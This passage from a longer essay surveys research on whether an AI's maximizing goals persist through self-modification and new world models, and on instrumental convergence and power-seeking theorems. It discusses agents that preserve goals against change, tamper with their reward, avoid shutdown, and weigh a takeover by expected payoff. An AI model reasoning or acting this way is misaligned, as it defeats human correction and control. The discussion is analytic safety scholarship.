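Incomplete preferences don't remove an agent's reason to acquire resources either. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and staples, which cost 1 each. It has no preference between ten paperclips and ten staples, but it prefers having more of both. It might make five of each with a budget of 10, but with a budget of 20 it could make ten of each, which it strictly prefers, so it wants the larger budget.

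A gap in the agent's preferences could restrain it if getting the larger budget meant giving up something it can't weigh against paperclips and staples. Suppose it also cares about obeying its owner and has no rate of exchange between obedience and office supplies. Then it doesn't strictly prefer stealing the money to leaving it alone. Whether it steals depends on how it chooses when its preferences don't decide the matter, and if it chooses at random, it will sometimes steal.

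## Whether a maximizing goal lasts as the agent learns and changes itself

An agent that can store a maximizing goal and pursue it well might still lose it. It could change the goal, on purpose or by mistake, when rewriting its own code. It could also learn better physics and discover that the goal refers to things that don't exist.

### The Gandhi pill

Arbital's article on orthogonality gives the usual reason for expecting a goal to last, using a story about Gandhi. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He predicts that he would murder people if he took it, and he refuses because he judges that outcome by the values he has now. His future self would be happy with the murders, but Gandhi isn't trying to make his future self happy.

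A paperclip maximizer would reason the same way. If it expects to make a million paperclips with its present goal, but only a thousand if it came to care about sapient life instead, it would count the change as a loss of 999,000 paperclips. Bostrom calls this tendency to preserve one's present goals "goal-content integrity." The tendency applies only to final goals, since an agent will drop an instrumental goal when it finds a better means. For software, he thinks preserving its final goals is in a sense more basic than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another carries on with the same goal.

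This reasoning doesn't extend to beliefs. If it did, an agent that believed the sky was green could refuse ever to believe it was blue, since it would now consider that a mistake. According to Arbital, a sensible agent knows it could learn more about the sky from its sensors, so it plans to change its belief if it does. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to plan to change its desire, because it wouldn't normally expect wanting something else to lead to more paperclips.

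Bostrom lists several situations in which a maximizer would change its final goal, though. One is social signalling. Suppose a supplier won't deliver steel to a paperclip maximizer because it doesn't trust the maximizer to pay. If the maximizer could rewrite itself to value keeping its agreements, and let the supplier inspect the code, it would get the steel. Other people's preferences about an agent's goals can have a similar effect. If the maximizer could make only a million paperclips by itself, and an enemy of paperclip maximizers offered it three million to give up its goal, it would accept. An agent can also have preferences about its own goals, such as a final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Bostrom also mentions goals that take too many resources to store.

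The bargaining cases require another party strong enough to have something to offer, so they matter less for an agent far more powerful than everyone else. A simple paperclip maximizer has no preferences about its own goals, so the cases that depend on such preferences don't apply to it.

### When the argument holds

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and showed that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and also chooses the utility function, or the policy for selecting actions, that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, less than 1, makes later steps count for less.

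Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Three kinds of agent would treat this discovery differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow in future | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future policy | Seeks changes that raise its score |
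| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Playing chess properly gives the program 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After typing the command it would play carelessly and get only 0.1 per step by its original standard, for a total of 1. The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and types the command. The realistic agent compares 1 with 5 and leaves its utility function alone. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing properly whatever it types, so it expects 5 either way and might type the command by accident.

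Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself will also choose optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent wouldn't choose to change its utility function, but it assumed that agents modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. The newer theorem applies however agents break ties, and it allows for harmless changes, such as an agent speeding up its code.

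The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will alter it, and how. It covers only the situations the agent reaches. It also doesn't rule out the chess program keeping its utility function but tampering with the chessboard software so that the software always reports a win.

More intelligence won't necessarily make an agent realistic in this sense. A clever enough hedonistic agent would just find the command sooner, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the usual way of building reward-seeking agents can create this incentive. The agent would then have lost its original goal, but it might not be safe. It might be indifferent to being switched off, but it might instead care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it very hard to stop.

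### Agents that plan imperfectly

The theorem also assumes a perfect planner, which no agent with limited computation can be. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. They calculated how much of the value still available after t steps such an agent could lose by modifying itself, in the worst case:

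loss = min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

This loss grows exponentially until no value remains, because the agent tolerates small errors and discounts future losses. When γ is 0.9, the most an agent can gain from any point onward is 10. A change that would destroy all of that value 66 steps from now lowers present value by only 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.01 might accept it. When γ is 0.99, a total loss must be more than 900 steps away to fall within the same tolerance, so agents that care more about the distant future are safer from this kind of drift.

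Mistaken knowledge does less damage. If an agent plans perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε, the worst-case loss is 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow over time. The agent keeps doing what is best according to its slightly mistaken utility function, and it won't change itself in ways it judges harmful by that function.

Limited computation causes the same planning errors that lead to the exponential loss. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself at any step and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Even so, their result means Everitt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to agents anyone could build.

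### Agents that build their successors

An agent can also change by building a replacement. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which create further versions, like a repeating pattern of tiles. To protect its goal, an agent has to trust its successor without predicting everything the successor will do, because a fully predictable successor wouldn't be much of an improvement.

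Early research focused on agents that act only when they can prove that an action is acceptable. Löb's theorem limits what these agents can approve. Roughly, a consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. An agent therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons by the same rules. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, the agent can't even affirm that its own present reasoning is sound. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each successor would be weaker than the last. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline, constructing infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

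The same obstacle affects much more than self-modifying machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

It isn't clear how relevant Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work is to machines that learn from data. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the agents they studied don't maximize utility, and that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. It also argues that a proof about the physical world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because the proof depends on assumed probabilities.

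Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this to sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. Their simplest agent chooses in advance a plan that covers every possible observation. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because it relies on one enormous calculation that no realistic agent could carry out.

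Their more realistic agent decides on each response separately, so it can work against itself. Suppose it must choose twice between pressing a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 in total for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other self presses green, it does better by pressing red. It could therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that the agent wouldn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assumed that such problems don't arise, an assumption they admit is "bold and unjustifiable" as an account of why the agent trusts itself.

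The 2017 designs that needed doubly exponential computing time were also tiling agents. They leave the choice of utility function open, and nothing in this research suggests that a paperclip goal would be harder to pass on than other goals. However, Arbital reports that Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that powerful agents with limited computation can keep only some tractable goals stable. Those might be goals about the agent's own sensory data, because these may be the only goals it can supervise properly when it retrains its parts. If so, a paperclip goal might not last.

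### Gaining power without losing the goal

The Arbital commenter who raised circular preferences also objected that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might refuse every pill that would change those preferences and still lose money to anyone who noticed they were circular.

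Keeping a goal can also conflict with gaining power. Suppose a maximizer can make 1,000 paperclips. An upgrade would let it make 10,000, but the upgrade is too complicated to check, and there is an even chance that the new machine will want something else and make none. The expected number with the upgrade is 5,000, so the maximizer goes ahead. If it faces the same choice five times in a row, it will accept each upgrade for the same reason. By the end it will be 100,000 times as productive as it was at the start, but it will have only a 1 in 32 chance of still wanting paperclips.

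This is consistent with the Gandhi argument, because the agent judges each upgrade by the goal it has at the time. It would prefer an upgrade that it could check, but it might not be able to wait for one if it were racing rivals.

### Translating a goal into a new world model

An agent might keep its utility function unchanged and still be unable to apply it, because the function may refer to parts of a world model that the agent has since replaced. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model might not include atoms, because they aren't fundamental in that theory.

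Sensory goals avoid this problem because the agent's possible inputs stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc still considers them unsatisfactory, since a machine's builders care about the outside world and a reward signal is only a proxy that the machine might manipulate. But if ontology change destroys many other goals, sensory goals may be more likely to last.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the old goal. He considers world models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model predicts how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent will then observe. A translation φ assigns each new state s a probability of corresponding to each old state o, and the new state inherits an average of the old values:

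U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

Suppose the old model has only two states, "diamond", worth 1, and "no diamond", worth 0. The agent then learns a better theory with three states, which correspond to "diamond" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The new states are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, since the remaining probability in each case goes to "no diamond". The 0.5 measures how well a new category fits an old one, so further experiments might never change it, even if the agent knows exactly what it is looking at.

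De Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one from the old model to the new. For each action, he translates the new state into the old model, predicts the result there, and translates that result back. With a good pair, the result nearly matches the new model's direct prediction. He makes the same comparison in the opposite direction, and a similar one for the agent's observations. He then searches for the pair with the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

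He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look alike. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The search found several local optima, which are translations that no small adjustment improves. The best of ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end.

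### Where the translation is arbitrary

The right-hand end is easy to translate because the agent can recognize it by sight. In the best translation, the middle of the five squares corresponds to the second of the original four with a probability of 0.503 and to the third with a probability of 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand on the original third square, the new fourth square would get that square's full value and the new third square would get about half. Another agent might reasonably match the squares by counting from the left, so that the third square remains the third.

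A small difference in translation can change what an agent does on a large scale. Suppose the diamond agent has 100 units of energy and adds up the value of everything it makes. A piece of the better material is worth 0.9 and takes 2 units of energy, while a piece of the doubtful material is worth 0.5 and takes 1. The agent could make 50 pieces of the better material, for a total value of 45, or 100 pieces of the doubtful one, for a total of 50, so it makes the doubtful one. If the translation had valued the doubtful material at 0.4, its total would have been 40, and the agent would have made the better one.

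De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. The method also depends on choices that another designer could make differently, such as how to measure mismatch and how much weight to give actions and observations.

Some critics of strong orthogonality think that any method of translating an agent's goals from an old theory of the world to a new one can distort them. The translation would be simple if new theories only added detail, as a street map adds houses to a map of districts, but physics hasn't always developed that way. Relativity contradicts parts of Newton's mechanics, so a translation between them has to distort something. An agent could choose the translation with the least distortion, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and that choice looks more like a preference than something rationality can settle. Since more intelligent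 agents tend to have more realistic world models, the critics conclude that an agent's goals aren't independent of its intelligence. They expect paperclips to seem a natural thing to care about only near the human level of intelligence. A mouse has no concept of a paperclip, and a mind far beyond ours might find the concept an odd way to classify matter.

This is a good objection to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, since the agent has to solve a problem beyond working out how to make paperclips. But an unnatural concept can still be usable. A superintelligence that has to predict what people will buy needs to distinguish paperclips from staples, whatever its theory of matter. It could keep its old concept of a paperclip for scoring outcomes and use better physics for everything else.

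*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* argues that a mind with such a fixed goal couldn't do pioneering science. Humans get through changes of worldview, or ontological crises, because they don't have one uniform goal. A person considers a new idea in different moods and from different imagined points of view, then merges the results, which leaves human values open to drift. If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, a machine rigid enough to keep pursuing paperclips would be too limited to understand people or exploit unexpected discoveries, and people could probably stop it.

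The human example shows that this way can work, but not that it is the only way. A machine that keeps a separate old category for scoring looks like a plausible alternative. The essay also concedes that its argument does not rule out large classes of dangerous AI. For example, a paperclip maximizer might drift to some strange new goal and then consume the universe in pursuit of that.

### Phlogiston, paperclips and free energy

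Some concepts hold up better than others as science advances. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. The commenter on Arbital asked whether powerful phlogiston maximizers are possible and, if they aren't, why paperclip maximizers should be any different. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases had different answers, and referred to the problem of an AI that can only consider classical atoms.

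The cases seem to differ in how much is left to translate. A phlogiston maximizer that learned modern chemistry might conclude that phlogiston doesn't exist. It would then score every outcome 0 and have no reason to act, unless it thought the old theory might still be right. Or it might look for the nearest modern equivalent, and two translations would be reasonable. The old chemists thought charcoal was rich in phlogiston, so the agent could hoard fuel. They also thought air in which nothing would burn was full of phlogiston, so the agent could remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, which would kill everyone.

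Paperclips are in a better position because people define them by their shape and use, and discoveries in physics are unlikely to show that none exist. The edges of the category are less clear. The same commenter wondered whether a maximizer might stretch the definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

Free energy, the part of a system's energy that is available to do work, has survived better than either. Nineteenth-century physicists defined it before anyone knew about quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics changed the explanation for it and improved some of the numbers, but still had to agree with the old theory about how much work a steam engine can do. A system's free energy depends on its surroundings, so an agent would still have to settle some details, but a goal of accumulating free energy would need less translation than most goals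 about the outside world. This makes the goal durable, but it isn't evidence that any agent would have it in the first place.

### The same goal or the same kind of goal

Even a badly distorted goal would usually still be an outcome-maximizing goal, because the translation gives each state in the new model a value and the agent still prefers higher values. If the translation squeezes these values together, so that the best and worst outcomes are worth 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0, the agent will pursue the best one just as single-mindedly. It would have nothing to maximize only if every state ended up with the same value, as happens when the phlogiston maximizer concludes there is no phlogiston.

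An agent will keep exactly the same goal only if it foresees how its own actions will change it, judges those changes by its present goal, avoids planning errors that build up over time, and uses concepts that still apply after new discoveries. No one has shown that an agent with limited computation can do all of this while becoming much more powerful. The claim that simple maximizing goals are stable is therefore too strong if it means that a machine built to make paperclips will always have exactly that goal.

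There is a better case that the agent will keep a goal of the same kind, at least when its ontology changes, but the case is weaker when it modifies itself. A hedonistic agent could give itself a perfect score for everything, and a botched rewrite could leave a machine with any goal or none. Tětek and colleagues bound how much of the original value such a machine could lose, but their result doesn't predict what would replace its goal.

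If a maximizer's goal drifts from making paperclips to making electrically charged strips that do the same job, the change matters little to the people in its way. Drift matters much more if designers have given a machine the goal of protecting people, because a slight change in its definition of a person could leave some people unprotected.

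## Why many of the remaining goals call for resources

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't value steel or electricity for their own sake, but it needs them to make many paperclips. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalizes from cases like this. It holds that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

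Stephen Omohundro had made much the same case in two 2008 papers. He expected advanced AI systems to have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom calls these papers pioneering but thinks the word "drive" misleads, because it suggests an urge. People fill out their tax returns, usually without any urge to, because not doing it would get in the way of most other things they want.

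Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom writes about raising the chance that an agent achieves its goal. This wording fits outcome-maximizing goals badly, because no number of paperclips counts as success for a paperclip maximizer. For these goals, the thesis has to mean that resources raise the agent's expected score.

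### Bostrom's case for gathering resources

People often gather far more than they need in order to gain status, mates or friends. Bostrom thinks a machine without these social motives could still have reason to gather more than the computers it needs to run itself, because the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. A machine with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies of itself and defences.

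A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. An agent that could build one would need only a single successful launch, after which the copies could spread across much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to compute better plans for the planet and to protect it.

Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose an agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, and a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 units ten steps later. At launch, the return is worth 3 × 0.9^10, or about 1.05, so the probe is just worth sending. The return from a launch a thousand steps from now is worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources it would use, so the agent will still want to send that probe when the time comes. If the return took twenty steps,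 it would be worth only about 0.36 at launch, and the agent would never send the probe.

Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still see a 1% chance that it had miscounted or that a paperclip didn't meet the specification. Suppose each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and no other action would serve the goal better, the agent will keep gathering resources for more checks.

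The example works only if the checks have no downside for the agent. If each check were as bad for the agent as a 0.1-point drop in its chance of success, it would do the first check and skip the second. A modest goal can therefore lead to unlimited acquisition, but even a tiny downside to each check can prevent this.

Bostrom makes similar qualifications. An agent that can't acquire resources easily, or can't turn them into anything useful, may do better to spend what it already has. If an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may already have taken everything within reach. An agent that isn't sure whether such rivals exist faces strategic problems that he says people don't yet fully understand. His case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

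### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give claims like Bostrom's a mathematical basis. They use a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies which action to take in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

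They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which is subtracted because the agent can't influence it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay forever either where it is or in one neighbouring state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

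These numbers depend on which reward functions are averaged. To avoid choosing, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. These rearrangements form the function's orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

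One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under some further conditions, moving toward the larger set of options is also optimal for most reward functions. A shut-down machine can't leave that state, so agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

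For example, suppose an agent can go left to outcome A, or right to a junction where it can choose B, C or D. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should go left only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

Rearranging a fixed set of rewards gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the four outcomes. Six give A the 10, and the other 18 give it to B, C or D. Swapping A's reward with B's, C's or D's turns each of the six into a different one of the 18.

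*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. The paper calls a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters, such as by swapping rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If n different swaps would each redirect the procedure from a smaller set to a larger one, and the resulting parameters are always different, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameter settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the four-outcome case n is 3, which gives the same three quarters.

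This matters for agents with limited computation, because even a poor planner can be retargetable. An agent that always went left, whatever its rewards, would not be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, treating the reward function as the parameter and the trained system's behaviour as the outcome. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

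But a larger set of outcomes doesn't always mean more power in the ordinary sense. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go down or make one of four other moves. If the player picks whichever move has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour one of the other moves as favour going down, but making a move other than down isn't a form of power. The theorem is relevant to power only when the environment makes the larger set depend on staying active or keeping control.

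### What happens when some goals are missing

Swapping rewards may turn a goal that survives the computational caveats into one that doesn't. A collection of goals is closed under swaps if swapping never turns a goal in the collection into one outside it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem explicitly requires a version of this closure, in which the parameters that result from the swaps must also be allowed. The caveats exclude nearly every goal, so the remaining goals could easily fail this condition.

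Suppose the only goals left in the four-outcome case rank either A or B first, with equal weight on each. Half of them then favour going right, instead of three quarters. In a goal that ranks A first, swapping A with B gives another surviving goal, but swapping A with C or D gives one that the caveats have removed. Only one useful swap remains, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of one to one instead of three to one. The share of goals that favour going right would fall to zero if every surviving goal ranked A first, and rise to 100% if the caveats removed only the goals that rank A first.

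A limit on memory could produce the even split. Suppose a world has two bits, so its possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Going left fixes the world at 00, and going right lets the agent choose any of the other states. If the agent's memory has room only for the goals "as many ones as possible" and "as few ones as possible", the first favours going right to reach 11 and the second favours going left to reach 00. In a ten-bit world, where going left fixes every bit at zero and going right leaves 1,023 states open, independent rewards would favour going right 1,023 times in 1,024, but the two counting goals would still split evenly.

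Most real agents would have room for more than two goals. In the ten-bit world, an agent could swap the values of two states by storing their names, which takes about 20 bits, and a little code. But if longer goals are rarer, as in the coin-flipping estimate, the swapped goal is about a million times less likely than the original. So even if the collection is closed under the swaps that matter, counting its goals might not show which kind is more likely. For example, if six goals carry nearly all the probability, it makes little difference that 18 others differ from them.

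Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad presses this point with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements in which he prefers crime, without making him much more likely to commit one.

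The theorems therefore can't show that most surviving goals call for resources, even given that paperclip goals survive the caveats. Showing this would require knowing how likely each surviving goal is, and nobody has a well-supported estimate of that.

### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis even for randomly chosen goals. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way.

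In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated choices, she tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later, but Gallow finds no general bias toward gathering resources.

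The bias he describes toward later choices follows from the same reasoning as the four-outcome case. Suppose Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If her desires for the prizes are independent draws from one distribution, the first prize has a nine-in-ten chance of not being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

Having more choices doesn't always mean having more resources or a better chance of survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, random desires will usually lead her to play, because far more of the available plans begin with roulette than with the safe option.

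He also warns that a bias toward an act doesn't make the act likely. People asked to choose a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

Gallow's random sample, however, would consist almost entirely of the patternless goals that the caveats exclude. He assumes that the value Sia gives to one possible world is independent of the value she gives to any other. A paperclip maximizer violates this assumption because it gives the same value to every world with the same number of paperclips. Such exact ties have zero probability under Gallow's assumptions, so his sample would essentially never include a paperclip maximizer.

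Gallow allows that Sia, while calculating digits of pi, might dislike taking time away from the calculation to seize more computers. But an agent that cares only about the final number of digits would seize them if they would produce more digits than it lost by stopping. Gallow assumes that goals are sampled at random only for the sake of argument, because people who worry about AI often describe possible minds this way. His objection succeeds against them if they rely on the whole space of goals, but it doesn't show that short maximizing goals are indifferent to resources.

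### Dreamland

The majority in the theorems also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) presents five challenges to the leading theorems. Thorstad's 2026 paper develops an example called Dreamland, in which the agent can enter a large network of harmless states instead of a single shutdown state. There it does things like count sheep, and it can move freely between the states but can never leave the network.

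Suppose nine Dreamland states replace A in the four-outcome case. There are now twelve outcomes, and if their rewards are independent, the best one is in Dreamland for three quarters of reward functions, which therefore favour going left. If the theorem predicts what real agents will do, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland.

Thorstad has some sympathy with the natural reply that a clever agent would notice that the nine states are much the same and treat them as one. But he points out that accepting it means giving up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If a large network can count as one state, then one state could also count as a large network, so the number of states no longer predicts much.

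A particular goal determines how much each state counts. A paperclip maximizer gives all nine Dreamland states the same score because none of them produces paperclips, so it has no reason to go there. It would resist shutdown because that produces no paperclips either. In both cases, its choice depends on how many paperclips it expects to make, regardless of the number of states.

### Results that hold for every goal

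*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to Gallow and Thorstad with results, some of which don't need swaps. The paper describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent could bring about through its later choices. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the other's lotteries and some extra ones. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't do worse in the more powerful position, since it could always ignore the extra lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, every such agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does strictly better.

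These comparisons hold for each utility function separately, so removing some doesn't change the result for the rest. If every goal does at least as well with the larger set, so does every goal that remains after the caveats.

The paper also considers a looser definition of power that allows outcomes to be swapped, under which the majority can disappear. Suppose there are three outcomes, X, Y and Z. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the lottery at the top into the first of the two below, so going down gives more power by this definition. But Z has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent that prefers X to Y will go up and one that prefers Y to X will go down. Since these preferences are equally likely, the extra option doesn't create a majority for going down.

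The results that need no swaps apply to fewer real choices. Gathering steel takes time and energy that the agent could have spent making paperclips, so it usually closes some options while opening others. The paper accepts that real choices will rarely if ever fit its strictest definitions, and that treating money or energy as useful for any end is an idealization. Searching through more options also takes time, which is a further problem for an agent with limited computation. Gallow similarly says it can be rational to prefer a shorter menu. To be sure the extra options did no harm, an agent would need a way to ignore them that took little computation.

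Still, the comparison suggests a way to assess surviving goals one at a time. If a goal counts something that takes matter, energy or computation to produce, an agent with that goal should gather more resources whenever the extra output outweighs what it gives up to get them. Paperclips, staples, diamonds and digits of pi all fit this description. Even the goal of having as few paperclips as possible could require resources in our world, because the agent would have to destroy existing paperclips and stop people from making more. An agent that wanted influence for its own sake wouldn't need an instrumental reason to seek it.

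This supports the claim that many of the surviving goals call for resources, but not that most do. The goals of bringing milk quickly and of switching oneself off also fit in memory and are easy to pursue.

### Some resources or enough to disempower people

Wanting some resources is very different from wanting enough to take control from everyone else. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

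- **Goal Realization:** certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money helps Thorstad achieve his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that artificial agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would lack such limits, or that the limits would be too weak.

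Turner and colleagues prove theorems about options and shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also say that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone. Keeping options open can even favour restraint. Their results suggest that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Gallow likewise argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

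How far an agent goes to get resources depends on how its score rises with them. Suppose an agent can either trade with people and be certain of making 100 paperclips, or try to take over and make 10,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails.

| What the agent's score measures | Score from trading | Score from a successful takeover | Chance of success needed to prefer takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 100 | 10,000 | More than 1% |
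| Square root of that number | 10 | 100 | More than 10% |
| Whether there are at least 32 | 1 | 1 | Never prefers it |

All three agents want enough steel for 32 paperclips, but only the first would attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success. The third has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it starts to doubt its count, and then only if it would have to give up almost nothing to do so.

Giving a maximizer some concern for people might not be enough to restrain it. In what Thorstad calls rapid swamping, an agent could achieve so much of its goal that the gain would outweigh the harm it sees in disempowering humanity. If the first agent in the table counted that harm as a loss of 20,000 paperclips, it would never take over to gain 10,000, but it would if the takeover were certain to succeed and would yield a million. Any fixed penalty has this weakness when the score has no ceiling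 and the available resources keep growing. Thorstad accepts that agents will probably be misaligned to some degree, but he doubts that anyone has shown they will be misaligned enough for rapid swamping to occur.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, people will find it hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. The paper leaves open how hard alignment will be, and it also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. On its account, the tendency should predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so it would have every option available from any other position. In the table, an agent with a 60% chance of taking over would try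 it whether its score was the number of paperclips or the square root of that number.

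## The claim that limits favour simple or influence-seeking goals

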